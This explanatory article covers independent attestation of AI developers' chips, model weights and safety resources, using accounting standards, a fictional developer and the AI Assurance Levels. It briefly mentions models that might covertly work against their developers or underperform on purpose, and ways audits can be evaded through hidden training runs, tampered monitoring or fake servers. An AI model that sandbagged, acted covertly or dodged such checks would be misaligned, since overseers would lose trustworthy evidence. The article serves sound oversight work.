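# Independent periodic attestation of the compute, model weights and safety resources of AI developers

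## What is attested, by whom and for whom

An attestation is a report in which an independent party states whether someone else's claim meets set criteria, based on evidence the independent party has gathered. Accountants write such reports on many subjects besides company accounts, including greenhouse-gas emissions and the security of computer systems. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make claims that could be attested in the same way, such as how many chips they have, how closely they guard their models and how much they set aside for making those models safe. Outsiders can rarely check these claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, argues that publication alone cannot solve the problem, because many of the details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to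 interpret. An attester can examine the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. If the attester returns every quarter or every year, readers can also see what has changed.

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkmoor, announces that it holds 100,000 accelerators. It owns 60,000 of these chips, which are in its own data centre, and rents the other 40,000 from a cloud company. The announcement is true only if "holds" includes renting, and who should believe it depends on who has checked the chips.

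### What a developer holds and owes

Compute is the capacity to train and run AI models. Journalists tend to use the word for chips, data centres and power together, as in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), while engineers often mean a number of arithmetic operations. An accelerator is a chip built for AI work, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A developer without the electricity to run its accelerators has very little compute, so a count of chips can overstate capacity.

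Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model. During training the developer also saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Weights are awkward to inventory because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so Larkmoor's own list of files would look the same after a theft.

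Developers also have debts and other obligations. A lien is a creditor's legal claim on an asset, which lets the creditor take or sell it if the debtor defaults. A bank that lent Larkmoor the money for its 60,000 chips would probably have a lien on them. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or capacity in future, and the buyer must often pay whether or not it uses them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

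Safety resources are the compute, money, staff, insurance or systems that a developer says it keeps for reducing the risks of its models. They are harder to identify than chips or debts because only the company's decision to use something for safety makes it a safety resource. The same accelerator can run a safety experiment one day and train a commercial model the next.

### Three parties and four parts

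The usual definitions come from the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (UK) 3000 (July 2020)* (2020), the British text of an international standard for accountants. Assurance is the accountants' word for the confidence that an independent check adds, and it involves three parties. The developer is responsible for what is being checked and makes a claim about it. The attester gathers evidence and signs a report. The readers rely on that report to make decisions, and they must include somebody other than the developer, so a check that Larkmoor ordered purely for its own managers would not count as assurance.

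Larkmoor's rented chips complicate this because the cloud company owns and runs those 40,000 accelerators, and so answers for them. In the Financial Reporting Council's terms, the cloud company is the responsible party, Larkmoor is the measurer because it does the counting, and whoever hires the attester, such as a bank, is the engaging party. The attester will need the cloud company's cooperation, which Larkmoor can write into its rental contract but cannot impose once the contract is signed.

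In an attestation, Larkmoor produces the figure of 100,000 and the attester judges it. If the attester did the counting and published its own figure, the work would be a direct engagement under the same standard, and Larkmoor would have made no claim that anyone could hold it to.

Besides the three parties, the English accountants' institute, ICAEW, lists four elements: subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. The subject matter here is the accelerators. The attester has to distinguish them from the figure of 100,000, because the conclusion will be about the figure.

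Criteria are the published standards against which a claim is checked, and without them Larkmoor's claim to hold 100,000 chips is too vague to check. If "hold" means "own", the right number is 60,000 and Larkmoor has overstated it by two-thirds. If it means "can use today", 100,000 may be right. Larkmoor might also have counted chips that are still in their boxes or have failed. The Financial Reporting Council expects criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers must be able to see them. A definition that Larkmoor had stretched to include chips on order would not be neutral. Relevance depends on the reader, since a bank that might one day seize the chips cares about the 60,000, while a regulator who wants to know what Larkmoor could train cares about all 100,000. For that reason, guidance from ICAEW tells practitioners to accept work for unidentified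 readers only if they can at least picture a typical one, such as an investor.

American audit rules rank evidence in a way that carries over well. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable outside source generally counts for more than evidence from the company alone, and evidence that auditors obtain directly counts for more than evidence they obtain second hand. A letter that the cloud company sends straight to the attester is therefore better than a copy that Larkmoor forwards. Questions to Larkmoor's staff are never enough by themselves, and more spreadsheets from the same department do not make up for the poor quality of the first. An attester who watches people at work learns about that moment only, and the staff may behave differently because someone is watching.

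The report then gives a conclusion, at one of two levels of confidence (reasonable or limited assurance), and the basis for it. If the attester cannot get the evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the attester has to disclaim any conclusion or resign.

### One claim, six kinds of statement

If Larkmoor simply publishes its sentence, readers have a company disclosure, which Larkmoor has worded itself and nobody outside the company has checked. The disclosure may still be accurate, and a listed company risks a lawsuit if it lies to its investors.

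In a financial-statement audit, an outside auditor gives an opinion on amounts of money. Larkmoor's balance sheet would include its 60,000 owned chips under property and equipment, at cost less depreciation. The 40,000 rented chips would appear as a lease if the contract gives Larkmoor control of particular machines, and otherwise as a running expense. The auditors may well walk through the data centre and match serial numbers to invoices, but their opinion would not state the total of 100,000 chips. A real filing has the same gap. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus names four families of chips but gives no percentages or gigawatts.

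To have the number itself attested, Larkmoor would first have to make its claim more precise, perhaps "on 31 December we had the use of 100,000 working accelerators, of which we owned 60,000", and define its terms. The attester would test that statement and report whether it was free from material misstatement, meaning any error or omission large enough to change a reader's decision. Agreed-upon procedures are a cheaper kind of engagement, in which an accountant does only what the client has listed, such as counting the racks in one hall, and reports the result without drawing a conclusion. The Financial Reporting Council does not class such work, or consulting, as assurance. A reader who sees "independently checked" in a press release cannot tell whether it refers to an attestation or to agreed-upon procedures.

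A certification body compares an organisation or a product with a published standard and issues a certificate, usually for a fixed term. Larkmoor might obtain one for the way it manages its hardware inventory, but the certificate would be the same whether the company had 70,000 chips or 100,000.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in a model evaluation, researchers typically give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. This provides evidence about the model's behaviour, though Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make the results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Readers might infer from a very capable model that somebody once had a great deal of compute, but not who has it now.

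Hardware attestation is a cryptographically signed statement that a chip produces about its own identity or the software it runs. It differs from an attester's work because no person weighs the evidence and there is no definition of "hold". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting on such techniques that it co-hosted in May 2026, reports that some current chips can supply proof that nobody has tampered with the code running on them and that they have loaded the expected model. If all 100,000 of Larkmoor's accelerators answered such a query, an attester would have good reason to think that 100,000 genuine chips were switched on. The signatures would not show who owned the chips, whether a bank had a lien on them, or whether Larkmoor had another 20,000 in a building it had not mentioned. Relying on the signatures also requires trust in the manufacturer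 and its handling of the keys. They give limited protection against a sophisticated physical attack, which matters when the party under scrutiny has the hardware in its own building. An attester can use them as one piece of evidence among others.

### Five questions about every asset

Auditors break a balance sheet into smaller claims that they can test one at a time. The PCAOB sorts these into existence, completeness, valuation, rights and obligations, and presentation. The same list fits a developer's chips and weights if protection replaces presentation. Protection matters because someone can copy weights without removing the originals, and the copy can take away much of the originals' value or be dangerous in other hands.

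| Question | For Larkmoor's accelerators | For its model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Do the chips stand where the list puts them, in working order, on the stated date? | Is there a file, and does it run as the model Larkmoor names? |
| Is the list complete? | Has Larkmoor left out a site or a rental contract? | Does the list include every checkpoint, backup and copy on a partner's servers? |
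| Who has rights over it? | Which chips does Larkmoor own, which does it rent, and which could a lender take? | Who may run, copy or license the model? |
| What is it worth? | What would a buyer pay for used chips of this age? | What would a buyer pay if another copy might be in circulation? |
| How is it protected? | Who can enter the building or cut the power? | Who can read the file or send it elsewhere? |

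The attester tests existence and completeness in opposite directions. To check existence, the attester picks entries from Larkmoor's list and goes to find the chips. To check completeness, the attester starts from something that Larkmoor did not write, such as a supplier's delivery records or a site's electricity bill, and looks for the matching entries on the list. The direction matters because a company that wants a loan has reason to list chips it does not have, while a company under a legal limit on compute has reason to leave some off. An attester who visited only the listed chips would not find the missing ones.

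### What each reader would do with the answers

Lenders care most about rights and resale value. A bank considering a loan against Larkmoor's 60,000 chips wants to know that Larkmoor owns them, that no other creditor has a prior lien, and what they would sell for second-hand. Ownership can be unclear. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that a separate company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic, and that the details are spread across four other companies' filings. The newsletter is a secondary source piecing together a complicated deal, but if its account is right, a lender who saw chips being used for Claude could wrongly assume that Anthropic owned them.

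Investors are paid after lenders, so they would compare Larkmoor's capacity with its commitments. Larkmoor can earn revenue from the 40,000 rented chips only while the rental lasts, and it may still owe rent if customers leave.

An insurer would look first at a developer's protections. Brundage and colleagues count insurers among those who need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist, and mention that insurers have pending requests to governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. An insurer that cannot tell a well-guarded developer from a careless one has to charge both the same premium or turn both away.

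Regulators can use attestations to check whether developers are meeting their legal duties and keeping their public promises. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in late 2026, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI may rebut these allegations. Periodic attested figures for the staff and compute the company had devoted to safety would not settle such a case, but they would give both sides firmer evidence than recollection.

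Other states would want completeness above all. OpenAI has previously suggested that developers might coordinate a slowdown at "critical junctures", and *AViD Workshop 2026* links that idea to a demand among governments and rival developers for credible evidence that the others have limited their riskiest work. A foreign government wants to know that Larkmoor has no hidden chips, not what its chips would resell for, and it may reject any attester whom Larkmoor's own government could pressure.

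The public has the least access and the least time. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, writes in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that a report is useful only when readers understand both its conclusions and its limits. The point holds despite her commercial interest. Brundage and colleagues propose that attesters publish a summary or redacted version and give the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would then rely on the attester's judgement about what to leave out.

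### What existed in late 2026

Most of the large American developers publish audited accounts. Alphabet and Meta have done so for years. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. OpenAI has postponed its listing to next year, according to the Hindustan Times. These accounts cover the questions about value and obligations, in monetary terms.

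Security reports cover protection. *System and Organization Controls*, from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, describes a family of reports called SOC reports, in which accountants examine a service company's controls so that its customers can judge the risk of relying on it. A customer of Larkmoor could learn from a SOC 2 report, the type that deals with security, how the company controls access to its systems, but would not normally find a count of the copies of Larkmoor's weights. Desai reports that the AICPA now pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests.

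Safety assessments are the newest of these and the least uniform. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions: confirming the developer's own tests, applying different methods, and contributing expertise that the developer lacks. It explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, which it linked to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, cover all three functions. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, that Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, but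 because this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, it is a borderline case of what accountants would call assurance. The assessors may see checkpoints, source code and training data, far more than the public sees, but their task is to judge models and safeguards, and nobody has asked them to count chips or trace liens.

State law has the same focus. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects future auditors of frontier models to act like accounting firms, but to verify safety protocols and legal compliance. Criteria are also scarce. In an article on accountants as evaluators of AI systems, the Journal of Accountancy notes that deciding what to measure can be hard without a comprehensive framework.

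None of these covers safety resources. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Readers therefore have no audited figure from which to work out how much of the research compute goes to safety.

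## What an attestation can establish, and with how much confidence

No one requires Larkmoor to hire an attester for its count of 100,000 accelerators, so the practice needs a justification. The usual argument has four premises, each open to challenge: outsiders rely on developers' claims that they cannot check, developers have reasons to slant those claims, publishing the evidence would expose secrets, and an independent party can examine the evidence and report only a conclusion. If all four hold, attestation gives readers more assurance than the company's word does, without exposing the secrets that full publication would.

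### The argument and its weak points

Most readers of an attestation cannot check a developer's claims themselves, but some can. A bank can refuse to lend until Larkmoor lets the bank's engineers into the data centre, and a large customer may be able to bargain for the same access. The public and foreign governments have little to bargain with, and if ten lenders each sent engineers, the same confidential material would be inspected ten times. Brundage and colleagues argue that one shared assessment lowers the cost of checking for everybody, most of all for organisations without their own experts. They also expect tests of public products to become less informative, because developers may keep their riskiest systems for internal use and publish less about weaknesses that criminals could exploit.

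Lawsuits are a limited check on developers' temptation to shade their claims. Investors can sue a listed company that lies about its hardware, but only once somebody has discovered the lie, and lawsuits are a poor remedy for vagueness. Larkmoor can mislead people without lying for as long as nobody has defined "holds". Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their reviews or approve a release early. They add that a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, which leaves customers unable to reward the careful one.

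An outside check would be useful even if every developer were honest, because close colleagues tend to overlook the same mistakes. When the British and American government AI safety institutes tested models before release, they found problems that the developers then fixed. Those results are only indirect evidence that an outsider would find errors in an inventory of chips, because the institutes were testing models.

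The need for secrecy is the premise that companies are most likely to exaggerate. Larkmoor has already announced its total, and Brundage and colleagues think developers could and should publish more than they do. Companies do need to protect the evidence that would convince a stranger, such as serial numbers, supplier prices, floor plans and the list of people who can open the files containing the weights. Thieves would find these useful, and Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. This risk justifies withholding that evidence, but not the totals, definitions or the attester's conclusion.

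An attester could also leak a developer's secrets, and one who works for several developers could carry secrets between them. Companies already accept this risk with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they pay to attack their systems. They limit it by having outsiders work on company premises, on monitored laptops, or in "clean rooms" set up for examining confidential files. Newer techniques would let an attester run a test without seeing the underlying data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one of these, a framework called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in production. Readers cannot check the attester either, so their trust has to rest on who chose and paid the attester and on whether anyone inspects the attester's work.

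### More trust than the report has earned

The objection I would least like to have to answer on behalf of attesters is easy to illustrate.

Suppose an attester confirms the 60,000 chips in Larkmoor's own building, and a newspaper reports that Larkmoor "passed its audit". Readers may conclude that the company has no undisclosed chips, or even that its models are safe. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a finding about one part as if it settled the question about the whole. An audit's findings could be true even if it covered the best-behaved model and missed a riskier internal one, or if the company changed a system's settings after the test. They could also be true if components that are safe separately are unsafe together, or if the public product is well defended but the weights behind it are not.

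The accountants' answer consists mostly of rules about wording, set out in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard on which the British text is based. An attester must not embellish the summary of the work, and may not award a badge or symbol without a written report that readers can easily find. If a law prescribes wording that would mislead readers, and no added explanation would prevent this, the attester has to decline the work unless legally required to accept it. Before reporting on one part of a subject, the attester should consider whether the company has left out more important parts with worse results.

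All this assumes a reader who knows something about the subject and will study the report with reasonable diligence. The IAASB lets attesters assume the same when they decide which errors matter. Someone who sees one line of the report in a press release is not that kind of reader. The objection is therefore serious for reports aimed at the public, but much weaker for lenders and regulators who read the whole document.

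### Three reports on the same chips

American and international accountants use different names for much the same work. The AICPA calls a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review. Both sets of standards change over time. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), includes an update from July 2022, and the AICPA published draft revisions of its own standards in early 2026. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, written by AICPA staff in the Journal of Accountancy, explains the drafts.

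For reasonable assurance, the attester has to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. At Larkmoor that would mean studying how the company keeps its inventory, confirming by more than questions to staff that its controls exist, and then testing the list against racks, invoices and a letter from the cloud company. The American drafts would have the attester assess the risk of error separately for matters such as existence, completeness and rights, where these are relevant. If the evidence holds up, the conclusion takes a positive form:

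> In our opinion, Larkmoor's statement that on 31 December it had the use of 100,000 working accelerators, of which it owned 60,000, is fairly stated in all material respects.

This still falls short of certainty, because the attester has tested a sample, and because most of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Limited assurance involves less work. The attester mainly asks questions and looks for figures that do not fit together, such as an electricity bill too small for 60,000 chips. Under the American drafts, questions alone would not be enough, but the attester would not have to obtain evidence that the information Larkmoor supplied was accurate and complete. Anything that suggests a material error obliges the attester to investigate further. Otherwise the conclusion takes a negative form:

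> Based on the work described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Larkmoor's statement about its accelerators contains a material misstatement.

The IAASB requires a limited-assurance report to warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. Limited assurance can range from a level that raises readers' confidence to a degree clearly more than inconsequential to one just below reasonable assurance, so readers can compare two such reports only by reading what each attester did. The size of error that counts as material is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, since it depends on the reader's decision, but a limited-assurance engagement is more likely to miss a material error. The chance of missing hidden chips would be high, because a site that Larkmoor had left out of both its inventory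 and its electricity figures would produce no discrepancy for the attester to notice.

Agreed-upon procedures, which the PCAOB's *AT Section 201* covers, would give Larkmoor's readers findings only:

> We counted the accelerators in Hall 3 on 31 December and found 9,984. We compared the serial numbers of 200 of them with the supplier's invoices, and 197 matched. We express no opinion or conclusion.

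The reader has to decide whether three mismatches matter. A bank with its own hardware specialists may prefer this report, since the bank gets an answer to its exact question and pays for nothing else, but most other readers could make little use of it.

If Larkmoor's records were too poor to produce a total, the attester could do the counting itself in what the AICPA calls a direct examination. The Journal of Accountancy notes that the company then need not devote resources to measurement, but must still accept responsibility for what is measured.

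Larkmoor's claim is easier to attest because it concerns a single date. According to the IAASB, it is generally harder to obtain assurance about a period than about a single moment, so "an average of 100,000 chips over the quarter" would require more evidence than a count on 31 December. If Larkmoor forecast that it would have 150,000 chips next year, an attester could conclude that the company had prepared the forecast properly under stated criteria, but could not promise that it would have the chips.

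### When the attester cannot give a clean conclusion

An attester may find that a claim is wrong, or may be unable to find out whether it is right. The conclusion then depends on how far the problem reaches. The IAASB calls a problem pervasive if it extends beyond specific aspects of the claim, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to readers' understanding. Supposing that an error of 5,000 chips would matter to Larkmoor's readers, the possibilities look like this:

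| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The attester finds an error | **Qualified:** 5,000 of the owned chips no longer work | **Adverse:** the rental ended in November, so 40,000 chips were unavailable |
| The attester cannot get the evidence | **Qualified:** a flood has closed a hall said to contain 5,000 chips | **Disclaimer:** the cloud company will not provide any evidence about its 40,000 chips |

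In a qualified conclusion, the attester accepts the claim "except for" a particular problem. In an adverse conclusion, the attester rejects the claim, and in a disclaimer, the attester states that they have reached no conclusion.

A qualification should tell readers what might be wrong with the reported number. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which governs audits of financial statements, an auditor whose scope was limited must word the exception in terms of the possible effects on the accounts. The auditor may not write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit". By the same logic, Larkmoor's attester would write "except for the possible effect on the total of any missing or failed chips in the flooded hall".

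An attester can also point something out without modifying the conclusion. If Larkmoor's statement disclosed that its rental would end in March, the attester could draw attention to this in a separate paragraph and still conclude that the count was fair.

### When the developer refuses access

Suppose Larkmoor proposes from the start that the attester never enter its data centre. If the attester believes this restriction would lead to a disclaimer, the IAASB forbids accepting the job as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it. If Larkmoor instead withdraws access partway through, the attester first looks for another way to get the same evidence. The refusal does not affect the conclusion if, say, records from the chip supplier and the power company provide that evidence. It may still affect how far the attester trusts everything else Larkmoor has supplied, because the IAASB treats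 a refusal to provide requested information as evidence in itself.

If the attester cannot get the evidence another way, it has to qualify its conclusion, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. Larkmoor cannot avoid this by asking for limited assurance instead, because the IAASB does not accept a lack of evidence as a reason to switch to the lower level. The American drafts are stricter about reviews. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the attester should withdraw, and should issue a disclaimer only when withdrawal is impracticable. Withdrawing protects the attester's reputation but may leave the public with no document, though readers who expect a quarterly report would notice that it was missing.

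Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite auditing standards, including *AS 3105*, as precedent, but the precedent is looser than the term "adverse inferences" suggests. Under ISAE 3000, an adverse conclusion requires a material misstatement, and missing evidence leads only to a qualification, a disclaimer or withdrawal. A developer with something to hide might well prefer a disclaimer to an adverse conclusion, and an adverse inference would remove this advantage of withholding evidence. It could also punish Larkmoor for its cloud company's decision to refuse access, which is presumably why the proposal makes an exception for justified refusals and provides for arbitration.

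### The AI Assurance Levels

The accounting standards do not specify how much access an attester needs to a model, a training log or a data centre. Brundage and colleagues fill that gap with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give estimated costs and dates, and describe the costs as very uncertain. They advocate auditing, and some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind.

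| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable already, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if large investments began soon |
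| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

At AAL-1 a small team examines one AI system through the kind of interface customers use. It can test several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about training. The team runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, tries to break the safeguards and interviews key staff. This can reveal dangers that standard tests detect, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It cannot reveal capabilities that take great skill to elicit, practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. An AAL-1 audit would add almost no confidence in Larkmoor's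 chip count, because the team would rely on the company's word.

AAL-2 covers several systems and more of the company. Auditors get partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs and data, records of how the company allocates compute, and reports of past incidents. They also see the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They repeat some of the company's own tests, check whether a model might be underperforming on purpose, and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. In the areas they sample, they can catch negligence, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. They can still miss problems elsewhere, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud. Larkmoor's auditors would see its compute records but would have to assume they were complete.

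At AAL-3, the auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they have full access to all models and training data. They run automated monitoring for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the developer has to fund the audit. Compute accounting, which tracks what computing capacity was used for, helps the auditors look for undisclosed training. They should detect most concealment, including large hidden training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. A company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others, and compromised chips from a supplier could also defeat the audit.

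AAL-4 assumes a well-funded opponent who will exploit any opportunity to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and try to defeat their own verification methods. They use hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs, and pay bounties to whistleblowers who report unaccounted compute. Governments would probably have to take part. Such an audit should find even fairly small hidden training runs, but it could miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

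"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Cost is unlikely to stop the largest companies from meeting these levels, since Anthropic alone expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. It might burden a smaller developer, especially if its competitors went without an audit.

### The forecasts in October 2026

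The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed. The closest test of the forecast is OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors. They provide some of the access described in AAL-2, and in places more, which suggests that developers and assessors can agree on ways to protect secrets. But AAL-2 also requires records of compute allocation and interviews across the company, and these are agreements to begin work, not completed audits. The forecast therefore seems about right on access, but the rest of it is unproven.

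AAL-3 was possible by early 2027, now a few months away, only if large investments began soon after January 2026. Even if the methods were ready by then, an engagement that started at that point would not complete two years of monitoring until early 2029.

The forecast for AAL-4 looks the most doubtful. That level depends partly on signed statements from chips, which are vulnerable to physical attack. This weakness is serious when the opponent has the chips in its own building. Unannounced inspections and dismantling sample chips would have to compensate for this weakness.

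### How the scale treats deception

"Limited assurance" means something different on the AAL scale than in accounting. An AAL-1 team takes the company's statements largely at face value, whereas under ISAE 3000 a company's written statements are never sufficient evidence by themselves, even for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. "Very high assurance" has no settled meaning in accounting, and they borrowed the idea from the verification of arms-control treaties.

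An accountant's level of assurance also applies to a single claim, so one report can give reasonable assurance on one figure and limited assurance on another. An AAL combines confidence with breadth, so audits at higher levels cover more of the company and examine it more closely. Larkmoor could obtain reasonable assurance on its chip count in the same month as an AAL-1 audit of its latest model, and neither result would affect the other.

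The widest gap concerns deliberate deception. On paper, an ordinary reasonable-assurance engagement requires more suspicion than AAL-2 does. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement includes intentional ones, at both levels of assurance. Attesters must ask the company about any known or suspected intentional misstatement, and must stay sceptical even of people they believe to be honest. The American drafts would strengthen the fraud requirements for examinations. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, let auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and make resistance to deception the main improvement at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

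The accountants' suspicion is limited, because the IAASB allows attesters to accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. If Larkmoor forged a convincing letter from its cloud company confirming 40,000 rented chips, an attester might accept it and issue a clean opinion. A team working at AAL-4 would want to visit the cloud company's building at short notice and count the chips.

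## How much compute a developer holds

Before an attester can count Larkmoor's chips, the company has to say which ones belong in the count. Suppose that a year after its first announcement Larkmoor still runs the 60,000 accelerators in its own data centre and the 40,000 it rents, and has also bought more. A reading of its contracts gives this picture:

| How Larkmoor has the chips | Chips | Running total |
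|---|---|---|
| Owned and running | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Leased: particular machines that nobody else may use | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Reserved in a cloud: a promise of capacity, on whichever machines the cloud company chooses | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Delivered, but still waiting for electricity | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Ordered, but not yet delivered | 50,000 | 170,000 |

Larkmoor could publish any figure in the last column without counting chips that don't exist. It could also publish 80,000, the number of chips it owns, including those without power. Even that figure depends on contract terms, because some contracts transfer ownership when goods leave the supplier, so Larkmoor may own chips that are still in transit.

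A lender would now look at the 80,000 chips and a regulator at the 100,000, but the regulator should not ignore the 20,000 in storage, since a new grid connection could bring them all into use within days. The 50,000 on order are as much a debt as an asset. No single total suits all these readers, so the criteria should require a separate line for each category. They should also define "running", because some chips in a large data centre are always broken or under repair. A workable rule might be to count a chip if it has passed a standard test in the past week.

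### Four units for the same chips

Suppose Larkmoor's 60,000 running chips are Nvidia H100s, launched in 2022, and the 40,000 rented ones are B200s, from the next generation. A simple count gives each chip equal weight, although a B200 can do the 16-bit arithmetic common in training about 2.25 times as fast as an H100.

Chip equivalents correct for this by converting all chips to one chip model. Larkmoor has 60,000 + (40,000 × 2.25), or 150,000 H100 equivalents. But the conversion rate depends on the job. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100 on this measure, but its larger and faster memory lets it serve many models to customers faster.

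Operations per second look more scientific but are easier to inflate. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives Larkmoor about 1.5 × 10^20. That figure doubles if Larkmoor uses the peak speed for less precise 8-bit arithmetic. It doubles again if Larkmoor assumes, as manufacturers often do in their headline figures, that the chips can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. Larkmoor could therefore quadruple its announced capacity without buying anything. Real training runs usually reach well under half of the peak speed.

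Megawatts are the usual unit for data centres. Larkmoor's 100,000 chips draw about 82 megawatts at full load, or about 160 including servers, networking and cooling. A developer that announces "160 megawatts" might mean today's consumption, the capacity of the building or the size of the grid connection, and a site can reach that figure on one of these measures years before another.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons over time. If Larkmoor replaces 20,000 of its H100s with B200s, its chip count stays at 100,000 while its H100 equivalents rise from 150,000 to 175,000. The most useful statement would be a count of each chip model, with any conversion rates listed beside it. An attester can check the counts in a data centre, and readers can calculate the H100 equivalents themselves.

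### Finding the chips on the list

A physical count begins with Larkmoor's list, which should give the hall, rack, server and serial number of every chip on a stated date. The attester takes a copy before the visit, so that Larkmoor cannot quietly correct it, and chooses which entries to check without telling the company. In the hall, the attester finds each server, compares its serial number with the list and has it run a short test. The test is necessary because accelerators usually sit eight to a server under a metal lid and cannot be seen from the aisle.

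American prosecutors allege that smugglers used fake servers to deceive inspectors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a March 2026 indictment over about $2.5 billion worth of servers bought by a company in Southeast Asia, many of which allegedly went on to China. When the manufacturer's compliance staff inspected the servers, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouse space with thousands of non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, after two men had used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, also reports an allegation that one auditor received photos and videos of the replicas while off-site, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for. The claims against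 the three men remain allegations, though The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that a broker has pleaded guilty in what appears to be the same case. Inspectors would have discovered the replicas if they had insisted on switching on a few of the servers.

A truthful list and a careful inspector are not enough if the company knows the inspection date. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a predictable inspection gives people time to move things, which is an argument for surprise counts.

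Counting needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors could start immediately if they had access to the buildings. Their research institute, MIRI, published a *Summary* of that work in March 2026 that still describes inspections as possible almost immediately.

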